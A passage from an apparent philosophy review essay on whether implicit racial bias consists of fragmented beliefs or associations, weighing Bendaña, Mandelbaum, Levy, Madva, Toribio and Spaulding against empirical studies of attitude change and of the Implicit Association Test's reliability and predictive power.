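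Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest how fragments form. When you visit a café called Bar Bert for the first time, your mind opens a new fragment with the café as its heading and stores whatever you learn on the visit in it. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in Bar Bert, you will recall its meaning faster after someone mentions the café. A subject that matters to you can also get its own heading, so a birdwatcher might have a fragment for warblers. When you look for information, you first search the headings and stop once you find the right one, so contradictory fragments are seldom active at the same time.

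If the two fragments do become active together, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to merge. They expect the mind then to delete the weaker of the contradictory beliefs or move it elsewhere. They doubt that minds ever erase a belief just because the evidence has turned against it, so moving it may be more common.

Mandelbaum had already suggested in 2014 that the mind might keep copies of a biased belief in causally isolated networks, so an argument could correct one copy and leave the others unchanged. The argument might not correct even one, since Juliet's mind could store the new information in a new network. He and Bendaña give the same explanation for the finding that people's implicit bias often drops after training and then returns within days.

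### Three difficulties with copies and merging

Juliet marks an essay on equality too low, which is a problem for the claim that active fragments merge. She agrees with the essay, so her egalitarian fragment must be active, and her low grade suggests that the biased one is active too. The two should then merge, and one of the beliefs should lose its influence. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that she switches between fragments too fast to notice, and they cite evidence that people can switch between trusting and distrusting in about a second. They also mention that two active fragments might exchange information without merging. But if fragments can do that, we no longer know when to expect a merger.

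Juliet can also know about her bias and think about it, which should bring the two beliefs together. Aronowitz takes an example of a conflict that survives such attention from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine writes that he had come to think that God is not physical, but he kept picturing God as spread out through space, and the images came back as soon as he drove them away.

The number of copies is also a problem. Mandelbaum supposes that the more important a belief is to someone, the more copies of it she has. He and Bendaña think the most widely copied beliefs are those about oneself, such as the belief that one is a good person. But racial equality matters a great deal to Juliet, and she has defended it for years in many places. Her belief in it should therefore be among her most widely copied, with some copies in whatever fragment she uses for grading. Mandelbaum could reply that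 copies come from exposure as well as importance, and that she has met the stereotype in even more places, though without caring about it. That may be true, but nobody has an independent way to count the copies.

### Bendaña: implicit attitudes are probably beliefs

People often deny that implicit attitudes are beliefs because these attitudes are stubborn and respond unevenly to evidence. In his 2021 chapter *Implicit Attitudes Are (Probably) Beliefs*, Bendaña argues that the usual criteria for belief fail to exclude them, and he presents this as a dilemma for anyone who proposes such a criterion.

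Such a dilemma can arise if responsiveness to evidence is the criterion for belief. If a belief must always change with the evidence, then many ordinary political and religious convictions are not beliefs. If it only has to be capable of changing with the evidence, then implicit attitudes also qualify, at least if Mandelbaum has interpreted the experiments on arguments and imaginary tribes correctly. A defender of the criterion would have to find a level of responsiveness that every ordinary belief reaches and no implicit attitude does.

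Bendaña then uses fragmentation to explain the data that make implicit attitudes look unlike beliefs. An attitude that persists despite a good argument against it may be a belief in a fragment that the argument didn't reach. An attitude that shows up in one situation and disappears in another may be a belief that the person uses only in the first.

He says that combining the two ideas gives simple predictions and may suggest new ways of changing implicit attitudes. From the principles that he and Mandelbaum propose, we should expect at least the following:

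- A correction should work best in settings like the one where the person received it. If Juliet's university trains her with photographs in a seminar room, she may still expect little wit from the cashier.
- Ten sessions in ten different settings should do more lasting good than ten sessions in one room, because they reach more copies.
- Going back to a place where she often relied on the stereotype should bring the bias back, as it did for the dog.
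- An argument should work better while the biased fragment is active. Evidence about her black students' work should change more if she sees it while grading than if she reads it on vacation.

The first three would support fragmentation but wouldn't show that the fragments contain beliefs. The dog's behavior fits the same pattern, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves allow that conditioning might produce associations. Only the fourth involves argument, so only the fourth could help show that Juliet's bias is a belief. Even then, the argument would have to have a greater effect than simply pairing black students with excellent work.

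### Toribio's dilemma

In *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind*, Josefa Toribio argues that fragmentation does not explain implicit bias on either theory of belief. If beliefs are dispositions, she says, calling Juliet fragmented merely restates that her words and reactions don't match. If beliefs are stored representations, the explanation may succeed, but the mismatch arises because Juliet can access only some of them in a given situation, and saying that she keeps them in separate fragments adds nothing to that explanation.

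Elga and Rayo have a partial answer to the first objection. A good access table is shorter than a list of the behavior it covers, and it lets us predict behavior that nobody has observed yet. If we have seen Juliet grade and sit on a hiring committee, we can guess how she will judge papers submitted to a journal. This is a modest explanation, like saying that someone is conscientious. But Toribio is right that it doesn't explain why Juliet's grading conflicts with what she says in debates, which is what we wanted to know.

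Toribio's second objection is harder to answer. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two databases but being able to open only one at a time, and having one database but being able to use only half of it. They also say they have no idea how to tell whether a retrieval failure comes from a bad search or from the way the mind has organized its information. Bendaña's dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), defines the minimal form of fragmentation as selective access to information, in contrast to access that is always on. On that definition, Toribio's appeal to access is already an appeal to fragmentation.

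This reply makes the disagreement partly verbal and loses much of what was interesting about separate stores. I think the fragmentationist would do better to reply that the separate-stores and access accounts make different predictions about correction.

If Juliet has a single copy of the biased belief that she can use only sometimes, correcting it once should correct it everywhere. If she has copies in several stores, correcting one should leave the others unchanged, which is what the dog's behavior suggests.

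Someone who thinks that only access varies can still explain the dog's behavior. Perhaps the dog remembers both that the bell means food and that the bell stopped meaning food in the second room, and its surroundings determine which of the two it retrieves. One store would be enough for that. To show that there are several, an experimenter would have to find that certain pieces of information become easier or harder to retrieve together. If grading gives Juliet access to a particular store, other things she learned in the same settings should also come to mind more easily. If only access varies, each piece of information could become easier or harder to retrieve separately.

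Toribio's own account is representational but has no fragments. On this account, Juliet has stored representations that involve feelings, and the context affects which of them guide her. The sight of a black applicant might make her slightly uneasy, and the unease might bring a low expectation with it, whereas a debate about research would not. In *How Memory Shapes Implicit Attitudes*, Toribio also describes implicit attitudes as emotionally charged. Her account is simpler than one with many stores, and it gives feelings a role that access tables leave out. But Toribio needs to explain why correcting Juliet's view in one context doesn't correct it in others, which separate copies were meant to explain.

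*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises a similar dilemma, that fragments may either explain very little or not exist. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take the second risk, because their principles about headings and merging are specific enough for experiments to refute. They suspect that the truth lies somewhere between separate fragments and a single web of belief.

### Is an isolated belief still a belief?

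Schwitzgebel is wary of crediting Juliet with contradictory beliefs in different parts of her mind. He asks how the parts communicate, how much they duplicate each other, and whether a representation that is cut off from the rest is integrated enough to be a belief.

To doubt a black applicant's ability when she sits on the hiring committee, Juliet has to understand his writing sample, the job and a good deal of philosophy. She needs much of the same knowledge to argue for equality. If her fragments don't communicate, each must contain a copy of much of what she knows. If they do, we need to explain why the research on race is one of the few things that don't pass between them. Lewis's two maps of Princeton also overlapped, but they were small, and he could easily have had two copies of the fact that the street and the tracks are parallel.

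In *Neither fish nor fowl*, Neil Levy denies that implicit attitudes are beliefs because they respond too patchily to a person's other mental states. Bendaña and Mandelbaum require less of a belief, namely that it can be true or false, take part in inferences and arise from perception. In *Beliefs and biases*, Spaulding (2021) describes fragmented belief as one of the revised notions of belief that philosophers use to defend the claim that biases are beliefs. She finds problems with both the defenses and the criticisms.

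A strict demand for integration would also count against treating Juliet's egalitarianism as a belief. Her view that the races are equally intelligent doesn't affect her grading or hiring decisions, so it is isolated too. Bendaña argues that the possibility of fragmented minds makes it hard to find a difference in kind between implicit and explicit attitudes. Levy could answer that Juliet's egalitarian view is connected to much more, including the research, her politics and her arguments with colleagues. But that is a difference of degree. If being a belief depends on how connected a content is, both of Juliet's contents may only partly qualify, which is close to what Schwitzgebel says about her.

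## Does the bias respond to reasons as a belief would?

Suppose Juliet's department sends her ten years of anonymously marked essays, and the records show that black students did as well as everyone else. Spaulding quotes Gendler's rule that a reaction comes from alief rather than belief if new evidence would not change it. The other accounts have different implications for how the records should affect Juliet's bias.

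| Account | What should weaken the bias | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Alief | New habits or repeated new pairings | A single fact or argument changes the bias lastingly |
| Structured belief | Evidence that bears on what the belief says | She accepts such evidence and the bias stays the same |
| Fragments | Evidence she takes in while using the biased store | A correction in one setting works equally well in all others |
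| In-between belief | No single prediction | Nothing in particular |

The last row is empty because Schwitzgebel describes how far Juliet matches a profile. If the records changed her grading but not her surprise at good essays, he would update his description of her.

### One fact against a hundred

Some of the best evidence for the associative view came from studies of an invented man called Bob. *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?* (Mann, Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) discusses one in which Robert Rydell and colleagues had people read about many good things Bob had done and then about some bad ones. What people said about Bob changed quickly, but their implicit attitudes changed gradually as the bad deeds accumulated. An association that needs new pairings to change should change gradually like this.

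In 2015, Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson gave participants 100 pieces of information that portrayed a man called Bob as good, then told them he had been convicted of child molestation. Their implicit attitudes towards him turned negative at once. If an implicit attitude were a running total of good and bad pairings, one bad item against a hundred good ones should hardly have changed it. The participants seem to have responded to how much the fact revealed about Bob, which psychologists call its diagnosticity.

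An associationist could answer that some ideas are so repellent that one pairing is enough, as with food poisoning. That answer works less well for a study that Thomas Mann and Ferguson published the same year. Participants read that Francis West had broken into his neighbors' houses, and they formed a bad impression of him. When they then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children, their implicit attitudes reversed. *Can we undo our first impressions*, a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that the change was considerably weaker when the new details did not lead people to reinterpret what they already knew. A good deed that leaves the break-ins unexplained is just as pleasant to read about, so pleasantness can't account for the difference.

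These changes can also last. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* tracked implicit attitudes over days, weeks and months in three experiments with 396, 375 and 341 participants. Evidence that was both diagnostic and believable could still affect these attitudes weeks or months later, even when participants already knew of the person it concerned.

Similar experiments are relevant to fragmentation. In 2010, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues gave people one kind of information about a man against one background color, then the opposite kind against another. The later information affected implicit attitudes only when the man appeared against the second color. Against a new color, attitudes followed the earlier information. A fragmentationist would expect this, although Bendaña and Mandelbaum's dog behaved in the same way without any argument. But in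 2017, Skylar Brannon and Gawronski found that highly diagnostic information changed attitudes outside the setting where people learned it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can treat this as an exception, because they say only that new evidence *normally* changes one fragment at a time. They would then need to explain why a highly diagnostic fact changes several fragments when Juliet's years of reading did not.

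### From strangers to racial groups

Juliet grew up with the stereotype, but nobody has known about Bob since childhood. Learning of one crime can also settle what kind of man Bob is, while no fact about one black student could settle what black students in general are like.

The largest tests on real racial attitudes gave much less encouraging results. In 2014, Calvin Lai and colleagues held a contest in which research teams submitted 17 ways of reducing the pro-white preference on the race IAT. They tested these methods on 17,021 people, and eight of the methods worked. One of the most effective was a vivid story in which a white man attacks the reader and a black man rescues them. Exercises that paired black faces with good words also helped, but asking people to take another person's perspective or to think about egalitarian values did not.

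Two years later, Lai and colleagues tested nine interventions on 6,321 people. All nine reduced the preference immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later.

The contest shows that a quick exercise rarely has a lasting effect on racial bias, but it doesn't test whether the bias responds to reasons. Pairings worked and appeals to values did not, which seems to favor Gendler, but the effect of the pairings also disappeared. Spaulding's more basic objection is that most of these interventions give people no evidence about the group. An imaginary rescuer is not evidence of how black people generally behave, so a sensible believer would not change her mind because of him. If her score changes for an afternoon and then returns, the bias may still be a belief from which she was briefly distracted.

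Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, came closer to testing that. They told participants that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse. When asked directly, participants treated the two as equally likely to be the doctor, but on an indirect measure they linked Jonathan with "doctor". Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. They explicitly answered that she was, but their implicit responses still favored Jonathan. When both people were men, implicit responses did change to match the facts, so the stereotype seems to have prevented that change in the case of Jonathan and Elizabeth.

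This finding is awkward for Mandelbaum because the participants accepted a simple, relevant fact yet did not use it. He could point out that a female doctor is no evidence against the belief that most doctors are men, but someone with that belief who knows that Elizabeth is a doctor should still stop treating her as a nurse.

Other researchers have found the opposite. In one study in *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects*, about 195 people took an IAT about individuals from different groups. Participants who knew only the individuals' groups showed no significant preference on average, while those who also had facts that contradicted the stereotype showed a clear preference in line with those facts. So people's implicit responses sometimes follow what they know about an individual and sometimes don't.

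A 2023 meta-analysis by Kurdi, Kirsten Morehouse and Yarrow Dunham combined 660 results from more than 23,000 people to examine what happens when two things appear together but their relation suggests the opposite attitude to the one their pairing suggests. For example, a medicine might always appear next to a disease because it cures it. On average, people's implicit attitudes reflected the relation more than the pairing, but the effect was 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 for explicit attitudes. The effect on implicit attitudes was larger for things that were new to people than for things they already knew. Results about strangers and imaginary tribes therefore probably exaggerate how readily Juliet's bias would respond to reasons.

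Long-held attitudes can change over years. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji found that between 2007 and 2020, implicit bias among American visitors to Project Implicit fell by 65 percent for sexuality and 26 percent for race. *International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair, 2025) covers 1.4 million people in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019. Such trends make it hard to argue that these attitudes are fixed, but they don't identify the cause. Over those years, people heard new arguments about gay people and also saw more gay people on television, and the mix of people who chose to take the test may have changed too.

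### A sentence and its negation

In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs* (2016), Alex Madva argues that implicit attitudes are insensitive to logical form, the way the parts of a thought fit together. "Anna outwitted Ben" and "Ben outwitted Anna" contain the same ideas but differ in form, and believing the first leads to different expectations than believing the second. An association reflects only that the ideas occurred together. Toribio notes that Madva leaves open what structure implicit attitudes have. Madva's argument requires only that a state insensitive to logical form is not a belief.

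Negation provides a simple test. Suppose Juliet reads one of these sentences about a job applicant:

- "This applicant is brilliant."
- "This applicant is not brilliant."

If her implicit attitude responds to logical form, the first sentence should improve it and the second should make it worse. If it responds only to which ideas occur together, both should improve it, since both put "applicant" next to "brilliant". Every time Juliet says that black people are not less intelligent, she puts "black people" next to "less intelligent", so if Madva is right, her years of debating may have helped to sustain the bias.

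Rozin's "not poison" label supports him, and so does a 2008 experiment by Gawronski and colleagues. Some participants practiced answering "no" to pairings that fit a stereotype, while others practiced answering "yes" to pairings that went against it. Answering "yes" weakened the automatic stereotype, but answering "no" strengthened it. However, the practice gave participants no evidence about the stereotyped group, so even a perfectly rational believer would have no reason to change her mind. The strengthening is still hard to explain if the practice affected only beliefs.

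Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, describes an experiment in which people heard testimony about fictional characters and their implicit attitudes changed accordingly. When the experimenters then told them the testimony was wrong, their implicit attitudes did not change back.

Timing may explain part of this. In 2011, Kurt Peters and Gawronski showed people photographs with descriptions, some of them false. People's implicit attitudes reflected which descriptions were false if they found out right away. If they found out later, their implicit attitudes still matched the original descriptions, although their explicit attitudes did not. It seems easier to store "he isn't cruel" from the start than to store "he is cruel" and negate it later.

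The most direct reply to Madva is a 2025 paper in the journal *Open Mind* by Kurdi, Zachary Weinreich, Dunham and Mandelbaum, *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes*. They examined the negation of bipolar adjectives, which have a ready opposite (someone who isn't tidy is messy), and unipolar adjectives, which don't (English has no everyday word for a person who isn't charismatic). An associationist can explain how people cope with "not tidy": they replace it with "messy" and associate the person with that. People can't do this with "not charismatic", so if the "not" makes a difference there, they must have combined it with the adjective. The researchers conclude that logical operations such as negation shape implicit attitudes as people form them.

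Kurdi and Dunham argued in 2021 that implicit attitudes follow people's inferences, including mistaken ones. For example, many people wrongly conclude from "if the light is green, he is kind" and "the light isn't green" that he is unkind. If their implicit attitude toward him matches that conclusion, it seems to come from reasoning, though the reasoning is bad.

So Madva's claim doesn't hold for all implicit attitudes. It remains plausible for long-held ones, since the evidence against it comes mainly from newly formed attitudes, and a later correction often fails to change even those.

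### Levy: too patchy to be beliefs

Levy denies that implicit attitudes are beliefs but accepts that they have a propositional structure. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, a post on the philosophy blog *Brains*, he calls Mandelbaum's case against associations convincing, including the example of the celebrity's washed clothes. But he thinks a belief should be available for nearly any inference to which it is relevant. If I believe that it is raining, that belief should combine with my wish to stay dry, my opinion of wet roads and my plans for a picnic.

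Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements". They are endorsements because they represent something as being so, even if the person rejects it. They are patchy because they enter into only some of the inferences a belief would, and some that no belief should, and because they respond to only some of the relevant evidence. On this view, part of Juliet's mind represents black people as less intelligent. This representation makes her want more proof of a black applicant's ability, but it never combines with what she knows about the research.

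Levy thinks such a state usually tips decisions where the person's beliefs don't clearly favor either option. In some hiring studies, people choose a man over a woman and cite his qualifications. When the experimenters swap the qualifications, people still choose the man and cite the ones he now has. The man seems to them to fit the job better, so they demand more of the woman, but they aren't reasoning from a general belief that men should get the job.

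Stammers argues that Levy has not shown implicit attitudes to be a different kind of state from beliefs. They would be different kinds only if every belief responded to evidence and entered into inferences more widely than every implicit attitude, with a clear gap between the two groups. She thinks they lie on one continuum and overlap in the middle. In one experiment, people saw instructions to pick or not to pick a word, too briefly to be aware of them, and followed them slightly more often than they would have by chance. Beliefs, meanwhile, can contradict each other without being corrected. Many people prefer a lottery ticket with a good chance of winning to one with a poor chance, but put a higher price on the second, so their beliefs about which ticket is worth more conflict.

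The lottery is a better example than the hidden instructions, which concern a momentary response barely above chance. But one good example of a patchy belief is enough to show that a state can be patchy and still be a belief. Levy could answer that most beliefs are much less patchy, which Stammers accepts.

Mandelbaum helped to write up the experiments on negation, and he can cite them against Levy's charge that implicit attitudes are insensitive to it. He can also attribute the remaining patchiness to fragmentation. A "fragmented belief" and a "patchy endorsement" have different implications. If inferences are missing because information is held in separate stores, they should appear once both stores are active together, but if the state is patchy by nature, they should still be missing.

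### What a successful argument would prove

Byrd warns against overinterpreting experiments in which argument reduces bias. An argument that lowers someone's IAT score shows at most that something besides association contributed to the score. Byrd compares the mistake to concluding that calories don't matter after learning that body weight also depends on other things. He accuses Mandelbaum of making this mistake by writing that implicit biases are not based on "any" associative structures or processes.

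Byrd also distinguishes whether a process is associative from whether it is reflective. People can deliberately retrain their own associations, so reducing a bias through reflection doesn't show that the bias had a propositional structure. He concludes from the strongest experiments he reviewed that implicit bias seems to be associative, though people can sometimes change it by reflection. He would accept "interactionism", the view that associative and non-associative processes can both contribute, if good evidence of non-associative change turned up.

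Later experiments give some support to interactionism. Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *Attitude change via repeated evaluative pairings versus evaluative statements*, compared learning from pairings with learning from statements. People learned as much from 4 pairings as from 24, which is odd if each pairing strengthens a link. Telling people whether the pairings were informative also affected what they learned, so they seem to interpret pairings as evidence. But what they learned from pairings was stable over a 15-minute delay, while what they learned from statements faded quickly, so pairings have some effect that statements don't.

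Toribio points out that information can also change experiences of pain and smell, yet few people would conclude that pain is a belief. About a third of patients feel less pain after an injection of an inactive substance if they think it is a painkiller. People who like cheese enjoy a smell from a closed container when told that it contains cheese, but not when told that the same smell comes from feces. Toribio argues that an argument could similarly change Juliet's bias even if the bias were an association. This is a good objection to inferring structure from change alone, but it is less effective against the Francis West experiment, where the change depended on how the new fact fitted the old ones.

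Implicit attitudes don't always follow explicit ones, as they presumably would if arguments worked only by changing what people consciously think. In four studies with 4,448 people, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris shifted implicit and explicit attitudes towards the same things in opposite directions. Participants either could not predict their implicit attitudes at all or could do so only when these happened to match their explicit ones. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious, and that people who predict them correctly are probably inferring them from other things they know about themselves. This fits Mandelbaum's claim that the states are unconscious, and confirms that a person can learn something and still have an implicit attitude that conflicts with it.

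### How reasonable are ordinary beliefs?

Spaulding thinks that both sides of this debate misjudge ordinary beliefs. Critics such as Gendler and Levy treat a bias that survives evidence as something other than a belief. But we can't tell which evidence should matter until we know exactly what someone believes. Spaulding's example is a woman who says that the 2020 American presidential election was fraudulent. Court rulings don't change her mind, because part of what she believes is that there was a cover-up. She would change her mind if Donald Trump and the news channels she trusts said the result was legitimate, so she has a belief that responds to what she takes to be evidence.

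Those who say that biases are beliefs have the opposite problem. They allow for fragmented or in-between beliefs, which guide action only some of the time. But one reason to call Juliet's bias a belief was that we could then predict what she would do and know how to reason with her. Loosening the notion of belief makes it less useful for both.

Spaulding suggests asking first what a bias represents, and she distinguishes three possibilities, which can be applied to Juliet:

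- *Salience.* Low ability just comes to mind when Juliet thinks of black students. Small changes in her surroundings could then alter her reactions, and the anonymous marks would be no more relevant than anything else.
- *Statistics.* Juliet represents most black students as writing weaker essays. The marks contradict this directly, so they should weaken the bias.
- *Explanation.* Juliet represents lower ability as the reason why there are few black philosophers. She could accept the marks and explain them away, perhaps by supposing that her department attracts unusual students. Better evidence would be that something else, such as who gets encouraged to apply, accounts for the numbers.

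Spaulding mentions a 2001 study in which black faces set off weaker negative responses when shown against a church interior than against a street corner. People may have different expectations of churchgoers, which would be a fairly subtle statistical belief, or a church may simply bring more pleasant things to mind. The IAT cannot distinguish these explanations. Only testing how the bias responds to evidence against one of the proposed contents could show which is right.

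Her proposal makes better experiments possible, but it could also protect any theory from counterevidence. Whenever evidence fails to change a bias, someone can say that the bias must have had a different content. To prevent this, researchers would have to establish what a person's bias represents before trying to change it.

### Where this leaves the accounts

The evidence counts most strongly against the view that implicit attitudes are only associations, and so against Gendler if she meant alief to cover all of them. Repeated pairing does not explain people's implicit attitudes toward Bob or Francis West. She could accept Nagel's suggestion and count those attitudes as beliefs, keeping alief for old and stubborn reactions such as Juliet's. But retraining has had little lasting effect on those reactions either. Gendler would have to say that an afternoon of practice is too little to undo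 a lifetime of stereotypes, which is reasonable but leaves her prediction untested.

Mandelbaum's theory explains new attitudes better than old ones. People who knew that Elizabeth was the doctor still associated Jonathan with the job. As with Juliet's years of reading, he can explain this only by adding fragments to his theory, and the evidence is mixed on whether corrections apply only in the setting where people learned them. So the evidence also counts against the simplest version of his view, on which a bias is one stored belief that any good argument can change.

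Levy's account fits the overall pattern best, partly because "patchy" describes almost any mixture of successes and failures. Schwitzgebel's also fits for this reason. To do better than either, a theory would have to predict which arguments will change Juliet's bias. A fair test would establish what people like her expect of black students, show them contrary evidence while they grade, and measure the bias again some weeks later.

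## Is there a stable state behind the test scores?

Juliet's bias is steady and broad, and all four accounts are meant to explain a person like that. But most experiments on changing implicit attitudes report how a group's average score changed, and a group could produce those averages even if nobody in it were like Juliet. If the Implicit Association Test detects such people, someone who scores high today should score high again next month, show bias on other indirect measures, and treat people in ways that reflect that bias.

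### Two sittings, two scores

Psychologists measure how well scores repeat by correlating people's scores from two sittings of the same test. The correlation is 1 if people's relative positions stay the same, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. In a 2020 review, Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average for IATs at about 0.50. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, report only 0.25 for the people in Lai's study of nine ways to reduce racial bias. Many of those people had just done an exercise meant to change their scores, so 0.25 may understate how stable scores normally are.

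Explicit attitude scores are much more consistent across repeated tests than implicit ones. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues pooled several hundred experiments that tried to change scores on indirect measures. Where researchers had tested the same people before and after the intervention, the two implicit scores correlated at about 0.35 and the two explicit scores at about 0.74.

One reason is that a single score is imprecise. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2026) estimated how imprecise it is. For each person, they drew a new set of trials at random from the recorded ones (so that some came up more than once and others not at all), scored it, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how far the scores spread. A race IAT score of 0.35, which Project Implicit used to call "moderate", had a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.68, or from almost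 no bias to a strong one. A score of 0 could reflect anything from −0.38 to 0.38. On most of their criteria, the IAT was still the most precise of the six indirect measures they compared.

That method covers only the uncertainty within one sitting. An older formula uses the correlation between sittings, *r*, and the standard deviation of scores across people, *SD*:

standard error = *SD* × √(1 − *r*)

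Suppose *SD* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.50. The standard error is then about 0.28, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 0.55, in each direction. The invented test-taker from earlier, who scored 0.55, would have an interval from about 0 to 1.1, so we could not tell whether she usually has a very strong bias or none.

### Different tests, different answers

Indirect measures also typically correlate weakly with one another at best, as Cummins and Hussey accept. They warn against assuming that tests measure the same thing just because we call them all "implicit". Yumusak, in *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious*, notes that measures of feeling, such as how far people sit from a black stranger, do not correlate with measures of stereotyping, such as how competent they judge a black peer to be. So we can't assume that someone who sits far from a black stranger in a waiting room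 also underrates black students' essays.

However, weak correlations do not prove that the tests measure different states, because imprecise tests can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation we can expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so we can expect two tests with reliabilities of 0.50 to correlate at most at √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50.

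A score also depends on more than the strength of a person's preference. Older people tend to show more bias on the race IAT than younger people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this could mean that they prefer white people more strongly or that they are less able to control a biased response. Some researchers use statistical models to separate these possibilities, but the ordinary D score doesn't distinguish them.

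*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of only 0.14 between race IATs and direct measures of explicit attitudes. It also cites a correlation of 0.27 from an online sample of more than 700,000 people. On all four accounts, people's answers and automatic responses should diverge, but measurement error may explain part of this gap.

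### From scores to behavior

In 2009, Greenwald and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behavior, judgments and bodily responses, across topics from race to consumer choices. Oswald and colleagues looked only at race and ethnicity, added newer studies and corrected what they considered errors in the earlier data. They found an average correlation of 0.14, about as weak as the 0.12 for explicit measures.

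In their more detailed results, the correlation was 0.14 for how people treated others in an interaction and 0.07 for subtle behavior such as posture, where many psychologists had expected implicit attitudes to matter most. For judgments about black and white people, it was 0.17 when the IAT paired race with good and bad, but 0.06 when it paired race with stereotypical traits. The last figure is the closest to Juliet's case, because her bias is a stereotype that affects her judgments, but it comes from only ten samples.

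The largest of these reviews, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), combined 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. It estimated how much each kind of measure adds to the other in predicting intergroup behavior. After correction for measurement error, the estimates were 0.14 for implicit measures and 0.11 for explicit ones. Because of the correction, the 0.14 is an estimate of what a perfectly reliable IAT would add. A post on the blog Replication Index, which is critical of the test, puts the figure for the race IAT alone at 0.08.

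If IAT scores and levels of discrimination both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.14, about 54 of every 100 people who score above the median on the IAT will also discriminate more than the median person. If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 50.

Kurdi and colleagues think an average like this hides large differences between studies. They found a correlation of 0.37 between test scores and behavior in 13 studies that set out to examine the link, used a standard IAT with clearly opposed words, compared how people treated two groups, and matched the test closely to the behavior. In six studies that did badly on these points, the correlation was 0.02. With a correlation of 0.37, about 62 of every 100 high scorers would discriminate more than the typical person. But Kurdi and colleagues picked out these features by comparing existing studies, and half of all the studies in their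 review had 40 participants or fewer. With 40 people, a study can reliably detect only correlations of 0.43 or more. Much larger new studies would have to confirm the 0.37.

Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek replied to Oswald and colleagues in 2015 that small effects can matter greatly to a society if they affect many people, or the same people many times. If bias changed one grading decision in fifty, nobody would notice in a single pile of essays, but a university that made 5,000 such decisions each term would get 100 wrong. Oswald and colleagues answer in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the societal significance of these effects is unknown, and that IAT scores have predicted discrimination poorly in every meta-analysis so far.

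The defenders have a good argument for taking small biases seriously, but it is about their total effect. A hundred wrong grades could come from two professors like Juliet, or from a hundred professors who each made one mistake on a bad day. Only the first case includes the kind of person philosophers have been discussing.

### Changing the score

If one state produces both the score and the behavior, changing that state should change both. Forscher and colleagues found that directly weakening associations lowered implicit scores by about 0.23 standard deviations but reduced biased behavior by only 0.10. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behavior by 0.39 but had no clear effect on implicit scores. When the researchers traced the effects through each study, they found no evidence that changes in scores produced changes in behavior.

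This analysis used only 63 samples, and Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that poor measurement could have hidden a link. Only 3 percent of all the samples used a procedure that lasted more than one session. An exercise may also change how someone performs on a test for an afternoon without affecting whatever makes her grade unfairly. The result is a reason not to treat a lower score as a reduction in discrimination, but a stored belief or association could still affect both the score and the discrimination.

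### Predicting one's own score

In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on several IATs before taking them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people predicted well regardless of how the researchers described the test or how much experience the participants had with it. Their predictions reflected something particular to them, not just a guess about how most people score. This is hard to reconcile with the later studies by Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in which people could predict their implicit attitudes, if at all, only when these matched their explicit ones.

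Other evidence also suggests some awareness. When participants think the experimenter can detect a false answer, their stated views of a group move closer to their implicit scores. They seem to have known about the reaction and kept it to themselves.

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues distinguish three things a person might know about her bias: its content, its source and its effects on her. They argue that people usually know the content but not the source or the effects. Juliet could know that black students strike her as less bright and still not notice that this impression lowered the mark she just gave one of them.

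Hahn's results are evidence against defining implicit attitudes as unconscious, as Greenwald and Banaji did in 1995. They are a weaker objection to Mandelbaum's view, because he allows that people can notice a belief's effects without knowing they have the belief. Gendler and Schwitzgebel don't have to change their accounts, because neither account requires the bias to be unconscious.

### The bias of crowds

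Perhaps the scores are unsteady because they depend mostly on people's surroundings. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, start from some puzzling findings. Average bias is robust, yet individual scores change within weeks. Young children show as much bias as adults, which suggests that people learn it early and keep it for decades, but this is hard to reconcile with such unstable individual scores. A region's average score also predicts racial disparities much better than a person's score predicts her behavior.

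They explain these findings by accessibility, meaning how likely an idea is to come to mind. A segregated neighborhood or a Confederate monument on the way to class may bring a stereotype to mind for whoever is there. They compare this to a stadium wave, where a fan's seat and the wave's position are better predictors of whether he will stand up than his feelings about waves.

The study that found a correlation of 0.25 for individuals took place on 18 campuses. When Payne and colleagues averaged the scores for each campus, the averages from the two sittings correlated at 0.72. When they randomly reassigned people to campuses, the correlation fell to about the individual level, so the campuses did differ. Such differences can be long-standing. The National Academies' *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, a set of slides on this research, reports that the share of the population enslaved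 in 1860 correlates with average implicit bias today at 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, argue that implicit bias is probably a feature of individuals that the tests measure badly. Averaging reduces random error, so in a group of 400 people the standard error of 0.28 calculated above shrinks to 0.28/√400, or 0.014. If each student had a fixed level of bias that the IAT measured poorly, campus averages would still be steady, provided that students on some campuses were more biased on average than students on others.

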